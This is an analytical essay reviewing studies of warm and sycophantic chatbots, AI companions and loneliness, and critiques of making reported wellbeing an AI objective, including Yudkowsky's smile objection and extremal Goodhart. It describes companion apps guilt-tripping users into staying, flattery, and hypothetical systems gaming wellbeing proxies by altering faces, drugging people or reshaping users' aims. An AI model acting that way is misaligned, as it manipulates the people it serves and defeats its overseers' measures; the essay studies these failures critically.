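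Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting had risen or fallen. In 23% of people, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependency. But a quarter of people would have shown this pattern if each measure had risen or fallen purely by chance, so comparing versions of the chatbot gives better evidence. The researchers estimate that one more person will show the pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm version is combined with personal conversations.

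After a month, the warm versions had made no discernible difference to psychosocial health. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing to measure emotional health, and questionnaires on loneliness and social connections to measure social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average benefit or harm is unlikely. People felt better immediately after talking to a warm version than to a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this boost faded over the month.

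At the end of the month, people who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so Kirk and colleagues suspect a missed opportunity rather than direct harm.

Access to earlier conversations made no clear difference to how engaging or likeable people found the chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from a five-day trial in which 992 people sought relationship advice. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them.

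### Whether friendly chatbots are supernormal stimuli

Engagement, attachment and the desire for future AI companionship all peaked at a dose of +0.5, and people found the warmest version, at +1, less appealing. If warmth in a chatbot worked as a simple supernormal stimulus, the warmest version should have drawn the strongest response. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop in appeal to the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. They had checked beforehand that the strongest dose barely affected how coherent the answers were, so garbled replies are unlikely to explain the drop. They also estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at a dose of 0.28, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023.

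A more careful version of the supernormal account could still be right, because animals' preferences for exaggerated stimuli generally have limits. Ross-Smith's gull chicks, for example, pecked most at rods of medium thickness. But the trial did not include the natural stimulus, a friend. The dose of 0 was an ordinary chatbot, so the results don't show whether any version drew a stronger response than a kind person would.

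People have an innate tendency to seek comfort and safety from particular others, as infants do from their parents. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship or romance, trigger this tendency unusually strongly because they respond to the user, seem to empathise, are always available and don't seem to judge. Friends and pets have some of these features but not all.

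As evidence, he cites a survey in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. They also expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology, though less than the death of a pet. But these people had chosen to use Replika. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users felt less close to the chatbot than to any of the people they were asked about. The difference could come from the apps' design or from the kind of person who uses each.

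De Freitas also argues that AI companions exploit the urge to look after anyone who seems distressed. He cites an audit of five major companion apps, all of which put emotional pressure on users who tried to leave, for example with messages that made them feel guilty for neglecting the companion. In an experiment, such messages kept people engaged longer, though someone who stays out of guilt may not be enjoying the conversation.

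### How flattery affects relationships with other people

Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real dispute from their past with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the sycophantic version were more convinced than the other group that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. Yet they rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher.

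This comparison probably overstates the effect of flattery. Cheng and colleagues told the other version to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so part of the difference may be due to its criticism. They also measured whether people intended to apologise, not whether they did. Still, the result illustrates a problem with relying on users' ratings, which leave out other people affected by the answer, such as the sister of the man who asked about his angry message.

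Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, made a fairer comparison by testing a sycophantic chatbot against a neutral one that presented several points of view without taking sides. In the first of their five studies, people wanted understanding and reassurance more from friends and family than from AI. In the second, the sycophantic chatbot provided more of both than the neutral one. In the third, people who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected that getting someone close to them to understand the same problem would take slightly more effort, and they were more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough.

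The fourth study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had none. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The difference is small. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random member of the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

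Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people and did not differ in emotional wellbeing. Because the study compared two chatbots, the difference in satisfaction could have arisen because the sycophantic one lowered it or because the neutral one raised it. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so everyday use might have less effect.

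Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation resembles a shift in the reference point. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points less understood by it than by other people, but with the sycophantic chatbot the gap was 0.13 points. A friend's understanding may be less satisfying when people can feel almost as understood by a chatbot without any effort. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. However, the researchers did not randomise how understood people felt, so something else could have caused both.

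In a study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people place more blame on someone they had argued with than a neutral conversation did. This suggests that some of the effects in Cheng and colleagues' experiment might shrink if the comparison were with a neutral chatbot.

In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which. When they had to choose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Participants had only three exchanges with each chatbot, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that some of the appeal might have worn off later.

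### Relief from loneliness

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found clear short-term benefits. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after either kind of chat, rose by about 5 after doing nothing, and showed no clear change after watching YouTube. The groups were small, with 54 people chatting with the AI and 46 with a stranger.

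In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. On most days they were less lonely after the session than 362 people who only answered the questions about loneliness. But the benefit did not build up over the week. Loneliness declined gradually in both groups, and after the first day each session reduced it by roughly the same amount.

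De Freitas and colleagues compared three chatbots based on the same model. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant by 2.1, while a bot that could help only with arithmetic, units and grammar did not reduce it. Most of the companion's advantage seemed to come from making people feel heard. So a developer can make a chatbot more comforting by designing it to seem caring, at least during a 15-minute session.

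UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues that tested whether such comfort lasts. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students either texted another new student every day, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students did report less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal.

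Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the students' did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return when messaging a person. Li suggests people need to give support as well as receive it. De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. The study's senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, thinks AI companions could help people who have fewer chances to socialise, such as elderly adults.

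The two results are compatible, because De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness just after a chat and Li's team measured it after two weeks. If loneliness evolved to make people seek company, a chatbot may work like a painkiller. An hour of relief is valuable in itself for someone who can't leave the house, but it might remove a new student's motive to go out and make friends.

Some evidence suggests longer-lasting benefits. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion reported better wellbeing, less loneliness and a stronger connection to their university than students without the app. The comparison group had no substitute activity, so some of the improvement may have come from the students' expectations.

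Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Loneliness fell very slightly, but so did the time people spent socialising. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or other outside events could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjusting for their initial loneliness and dependence. But participants chose how long to use it, and people having a bad month may have used it more.

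### Advice that people follow

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied whether a chatbot's advice improves people's lives by having 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with about 60% of the hobby group. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice about small matters.

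Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower wellbeing than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported larger improvements than those who did not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, and people already motivated to change may have been more likely to follow the advice. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user led to slightly higher wellbeing at the follow-up than withholding them, but no higher than among people who had discussed hobbies.

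Both groups talked to an AI, so the trial does not show that the advice was useless compared with no conversation. The early dip in wellbeing may have come from the subject rather than the chatbot, since thinking about an illness is less pleasant than thinking about gardening. A developer who trained a chatbot on users' mood right after each conversation could therefore teach it to change the subject when someone mentions a worrying symptom.

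## Reported wellbeing as an AI objective

A developer who found that a chatbot avoided worrying subjects to protect users' mood could look for a better measure of happiness. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed one in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He expected people to build machines far more intelligent than themselves. He doubted that laws such as Isaac Asimov's rules for robots could restrain them, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine would find the loopholes. He wanted to give the machines an emotion instead, an unconditional love for all humans.

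Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness rewarded their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The intelligent machines could also learn to predict future happiness, health and wealth, and to value those. A smile would serve the same purpose as an answer to a survey, as an outward sign of feeling that a machine can score.

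Hibbard himself warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness. If three people's happiness is 8, 8 and 2, the average is 6, but it rises to 8 if the third person dies. He wanted a machine to value people the way a mother values each of her children, giving most attention to the one who needs it.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, asked whether a machine with the values Hibbard proposed and enough power would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiling faces. In the email *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that by the time anyone could build such a machine, it would recognise human expressions better than people do, so pictures would not fool it.

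Yudkowsky replies in *Magical Categories* that more than one rule can fit the same training examples. If trainers label three smiles as positive and some frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative, the rule "a smiling human" fits every example, but so does "anything shaped like a smile", which includes a molecular picture of one. The examples don't determine which rule the machine should learn, because the trainers never thought to include such a picture.

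This part of the objection is somewhat weaker now, because today's language models can easily explain why a picture of a smile isn't a happy person. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that these models absorb human values from the text they learn from. He also repeats the critics' remark that confusing happiness with smileys shows little intelligence.

But Yudkowsky has a second argument, in which the machine recognises real human smiles perfectly. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it passes every test. Once it is powerful, it can get more of them by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. Heylighen himself gives the example of teachers who teach to the test. They know that a high score is not the same as understanding, but they raise scores anyway because their school rewards it. Heylighen doubts that language models have any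 drive of their own to dominate people, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only a system that is very good at raising its score.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) concedes that his original proposal might lead AI systems to alter humans so that they express more happiness. His new design judges possible futures by people's present values. The system first learns a model of the world and the people in it. For each plan, it simulates every person as they are now, shows each simulated person a short visualisation of the resulting future, and asks them to rate it from 0 to 1. It then averages the ratings. Wiring people's faces to look happy wouldn't raise the average, because their present selves would rate that future very low. Killing unhappy people wouldn't raise it either, because anyone who would be dead counts as 0.

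This blocks Yudkowsky's example, but it also changes the objective. In Robson and Samuelson's terms, the system now maximises decision utility, or how good a future looks in advance, rather than how it will feel to live in. Students in Michigan, for example, would presumably rate a future in California too highly. Hibbard also thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems kept serving outdated values, so his system has to relearn people's values from time to time. By then it will have influenced those values, even if it never had a motive to.

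### Three premises

There are reasons to make reported wellbeing an AI system's objective apart from Hibbard's designs. People usually know more about how their lives are going than a software company does. Their answers are also informative. Kaiser and Oswald found that job satisfaction predicted who would quit. A developer who relies on these answers doesn't have to decide what a good life is. Developers have to reward something, and clicks and time spent, though easier to collect, track welfare even less closely.

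To get from these points to a safe objective, a developer needs three premises:

1. People's reports track their welfare in the conditions where researchers validated the questions.
2. The reports still track welfare in the conditions that the AI system creates.
3. People go on answering honestly when someone gains from a high score.

The first is reasonable for broad comparisons, such as between employed and unemployed people, but less so for exact amounts. The third is doubtful, because a companion app that makes users feel guilty for leaving could also make them feel guilty for giving it a low rating. But institutions can protect honesty, for example by having an independent body collect the answers anonymously and keep individual ratings from the company.

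The second premise is the weakest, because it can fail even if everyone answers honestly. Researchers validate a survey question on people living more or less ordinary lives, but an AI system that maximises the answers can change how people live, and so cause the environmental shift that breaks the correlation between reported and actual wellbeing. Antifreeze's misleading sweetness is a coincidence, whereas a system that searches for whatever raises reported wellbeing will favour cases where people report more wellbeing than they have, because those reports also count towards its objective.

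### What happens when a system picks the highest score

Suppose a system can choose among 1,000 options, such as different ways of talking to a lonely man. The options' true value to him follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system can observe only the rating he would give each option, which is its true value plus a random error. For the 900 familiar options, the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The other 100 are unlike anything in the validation studies, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3.

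| | 900 familiar options | 100 novel options |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ratings | √(1 + 1) = 1.41 | √(1 + 9) = 3.16 |
| Highest rating, on average | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| Share of a rating that reflects true value | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Expected true value of the top-rated option | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The system picks the novel option because 7.9 is more than 4.5, and so gives up an option worth nearly three times as much. Over many repetitions, it would pick a novel option more than 99% of the time. Yet the ratings are right on average for both groups, and a researcher who tested a few options at random would find that higher ratings went with higher value.

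A weaker system that could compare only ten options, nine familiar and one novel, would do better. It would pick the novel one about a quarter of the time, and its choices would be worth about 0.9 on average. Searching a hundred times as many options lowers that average to 0.8. Yudkowsky's machine similarly behaves well until it becomes powerful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this general pattern *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Actions that score extremely well on a proxy tend to be ones that manipulate it, even though typical actions don't.

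Novel options can be the best ones. If they also varied three times as much in true value, the top-rated one would be worth about 5.3, and the system would be right to choose it. Anaesthetics were once a novel option of this kind. Without that extra variation in true value, a system that knew the size of the errors could correct for them by halving the ratings of familiar options and dividing those of novel ones by ten, and would then choose the familiar option. But somebody has to find out how large the errors are, and people can't provide that evidence about ways of living that nobody has tried.

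### Direct stimulation of pleasure

A hedonist may reply that this example misdescribes the danger, because a pleasant feeling can't lose its value in a new environment and only the report of it can go wrong. The obvious remedy is to measure feelings more directly.

*Values, Valence, and Alignment*, a forum post, comes close to identifying value with valence. It proposes that the brain constructs a person's values by combining many signals of valence. An AI system would be aligned with that person, roughly, if it ranked possible states of the world in the order given by the combined signals. The proposal depends on neuroscientists being able to find and add up the signals.

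If drugs and electrodes could keep reported wellbeing high, a powerful system built to maximise it might do little to improve people's jobs or friendships. Suppose an ordinary good life averages +1 on a scale from −3 to +3, and a combination of drugs and electrodes could hold someone at +3. Summed hourly over sixteen waking hours, the ordinary day scores 16 and the stimulated day 48. A system that maximised the total would stimulate everyone as soon as it could keep them alive that way, and it would be working as designed.

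Some hedonists would accept an AI that drugged people to raise their reported wellbeing, provided that the pleasure was real and lasted. Opioids lead to tolerance and misery, but a sufficiently advanced system might find drugs that don't. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* rejects the outcome because it matters whether people reach a state through their own efforts, and because being controlled by an outside agent can make a life worse even if nobody notices. People who would refuse Nozick's experience machine have even more reason to object here, since the machine's users at least chose to plug in.

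The second premise applies to hedonists too. Scientists would have to validate any brain measure of pleasure on ordinary brains, but a system could then put brains into states they had never examined. For example, a powerful machine built on the old belief that dopamine produces pleasure would have left people craving things intensely without enjoying them more.

### Longer horizons

Much recent work on AI and wellbeing assumes that the main fault is asking people too soon. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose that every language model provider offer at least one mode trained and judged on users' long-term wellbeing. Users would have to opt in, and could choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. Days or weeks later, those who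 agreed would answer questions from established questionnaires, and researchers would also look at outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals.

One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. An answer like "they're probably just busy" is comforting, and fine to give once. But after several weeks of such answers, the user may have put off looking honestly at the relationship. Ratings of individual answers would not count against the chatbot, but a follow-up might.

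A longer horizon does remove some errors. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, the extra appeal of warm chatbots shrank by more than half within a month. But late answers are hard to learn from. If the user receives 20 answers a day for 30 days, one follow-up score has to show which of 600 answers helped, and the user's job, health and family also affect that score. Anderson and colleagues call this a *credit-assignment problem*, and suggest three ways to deal with it:

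- score each answer for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective;
- train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out;
- compare whole series of conversations by their outcomes, and reward the kind that people regretted less.

The first two are faster, but they replace the delayed outcome with a new proxy. A chatbot might learn to invite users to consider other perspectives in every answer, whether or not it helped. It might also find conversations that the second model rates too highly, as Yudkowsky's machine exploits the smile recogniser. Comparing whole series avoids these proxies but takes a long time. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) warns that optimising over long timescales makes it harder to test systems quickly and repeatedly. If the follow-up comes after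 six months, a developer who waits for each result can complete only two rounds a year.

The same paper notes that wellbeing often adapts quickly. Measuring it after a long delay can therefore hide a lasting benefit as well as filter out a passing pleasure. If a chatbot helps a man find a much better job, he may report the same satisfaction a year later as someone it didn't help.

A system that optimises over a longer period also has more time to change the user. If it aims to minimise regret, it could persuade a student not to apply to medical school. She would never find out whether she would have got in, so she might have little to regret, and six months later she could sincerely say so.

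In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, define *alignment myopia* as training on what users prefer in the moment and neglecting what happens later. They want developers to consider long-term effects on thinking, relationships, emotions and a person's sense of agency. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made the doctors more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. Doctors could easily be satisfied with such a tool even as they lost expertise.

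Denton and colleagues also describe an earlier attempt to optimise for longer-term outcomes. Companies first designed recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, to increase clicks and views. When they realised that these often diverged from users' longer-term interests, they turned to "long-term value". In practice they mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back, which can be a sign of addiction. Chatbot companies would be tempted to do the same, since they already have data on who returns but would have to pay for surveys that follow people for years.

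Anderson and colleagues propose using follow-ups first to evaluate systems, and training on them only after validation. This order is probably the most useful safeguard in their proposal, because a system has much less opportunity to exploit a measure that developers keep out of training. A developer who tests twenty versions and releases the one with the best follow-up scores is still selecting for errors in those scores, but far less strongly than by training on them directly.

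### More measures

Another approach is to measure several parts of a good life at once. The psychologist Martin Seligman's PERMA model of wellbeing covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) argues that a measure of this kind would exclude some, but not all, of the well-known examples of an AI system granting a wish in a terrible way. A man with electrodes in his brain might score the maximum for positive emotion and nothing for relationships. But if the system also gave him artificial friends and easy triumphs that he believed were real, he could sincerely report high scores on all five.

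Extra measures help more when they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose the system in the earlier example averages nine ratings of each option, with independent errors. The best familiar option now scores about 3.4 and is worth 3.0, while the best novel one scores about 3.5 and is worth 1.8. The system still picks a novel option about half the time, but it does far better than with one rating. If all nine ratings share the same error, averaging them is no better than using one. When someone answers nine questions just after the chatbot has lifted their mood, their answers are closer to this second case.

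In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) measure physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing by combining people's answers to questionnaires with records such as sick leave, household debt and air quality. The records provide a check on the answers, because a flattering chatbot can raise satisfaction scores without improving anyone's finances. But the records are also ambiguous. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that more visits to support services could mean that people are worse off or that help has become easier to get.

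They suggest giving an AI system the objective

R = αΠ + βF,

where Π is profit, engagement or output, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. As AI makes goods abundant, β should rise towards 1. In its simplest form, F is a weighted sum of the six dimensions, so a large gain in one can conceal a loss in another. They therefore add safeguards against unacceptable losses in any one dimension, and stress that their framework is not a ready-made reward function. That caution is wise, because the formula becomes one as soon as a developer trains a system on it.

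They also cite the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores models' answers on seven dimensions and combines the scores with a geometric mean. This makes one low score lower the result more than it would with an ordinary average. For example, scores of 90, 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 63 but a geometric mean of (90 × 90 × 10)^(1/3), or 43. The benchmark tested 28 models but did not measure how their answers affected the people who read them.

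Evolution is the best precedent for using many measures. Heylighen describes taste, pain, fear and other evolved responses as substitutes for natural selection, because each one rejects a harmful action before it can kill the animal. These responses check one another, and the animal doesn't act on a single total. But selection took an enormous number of generations to produce them, by eliminating animals that made systematic mistakes. Developers can't learn from their mistakes in that way, and even the evolved responses did not prepare people for refined sugar.

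### Who decides what is good for the user

Reported wellbeing was appealing partly because developers wouldn't have to impose their own idea of a good life. Longer horizons and extra measures bring that problem back, because someone has to decide that next month's answer counts for more than tonight's, or how much a person's spiritual wellbeing matters compared with their savings. Critics call this paternalism, because the system overrides what people want in favor of what its designers think is good for them.

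Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode themselves, could leave it at any time, and would get a brief reason whenever the chatbot disagreed with them. They admit that this doesn't remove all paternalism, since the default setting and the wording of the menu also steer people.

Better menus can't remove the trade-off between helping a user keep to an earlier decision and letting him change his mind. Suppose a man chooses the coach in January because he wants to stop sending angry messages to his brother. One night in March he is furious, and the coach asks him to wait until morning. If he can switch to the concierge with one click, he can bypass the coach just when he needs it, but if he can't, the company is holding him to his earlier decision against his present wishes. A short delay before the switch might be a reasonable compromise, as long as he agreed to it in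 advance.

Making the coach opt-in also limits how many people benefit. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, more than half the participants chose to continue with the flattering chatbot, so those most attracted to flattery may never choose a coach. Self-selection also makes the coach harder to evaluate, because people who choose it may already be more motivated than those who don't. Researchers could avoid this problem by recruiting people who are willing to use either mode and assigning them at random.

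In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but they oppose treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise. They want people and communities to decide for themselves what flourishing means, and they distinguish guidance a user has consented to from goals that experts define and enforce. A person could choose a system that simply follows instructions or one that helps them live up to their longer-term aims.

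This is a better answer to paternalism than any fixed list of goods, and a system that doesn't maximise a score has less reason to look for strange ways to raise it. However, this approach assumes that the user's aims are independent of the system. After a year of daily conversations, a chatbot may have helped to form the aims its user now asks it to serve. Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest that aiming at flourishing could steer models away from faults such as sycophancy before those faults cause harm. They base this on an analogy with positive psychology, which has helped to reduce psychiatric symptoms in people.

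### Developers' stated policies

Some contributors to *Positive Alignment* work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the paper is not company policy. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it cared less about clicks or time spent in ChatGPT than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also said that it paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. Return visits are also the measure that recommender systems adopted. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to the standard safety tests for its future models.

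In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude can give someone a piece of code without teaching them to write it. It tells Claude not to flatter users or encourage isolation, but also to avoid paternalism and moralising.

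These are principles for good conduct rather than a wellbeing score for Claude to maximise, so Claude is less likely to exploit the errors in any one measure. Training still requires a person or another model to judge whether an answer serves the user's flourishing, and that judge usually sees the conversation but not how the user fares over the following year.
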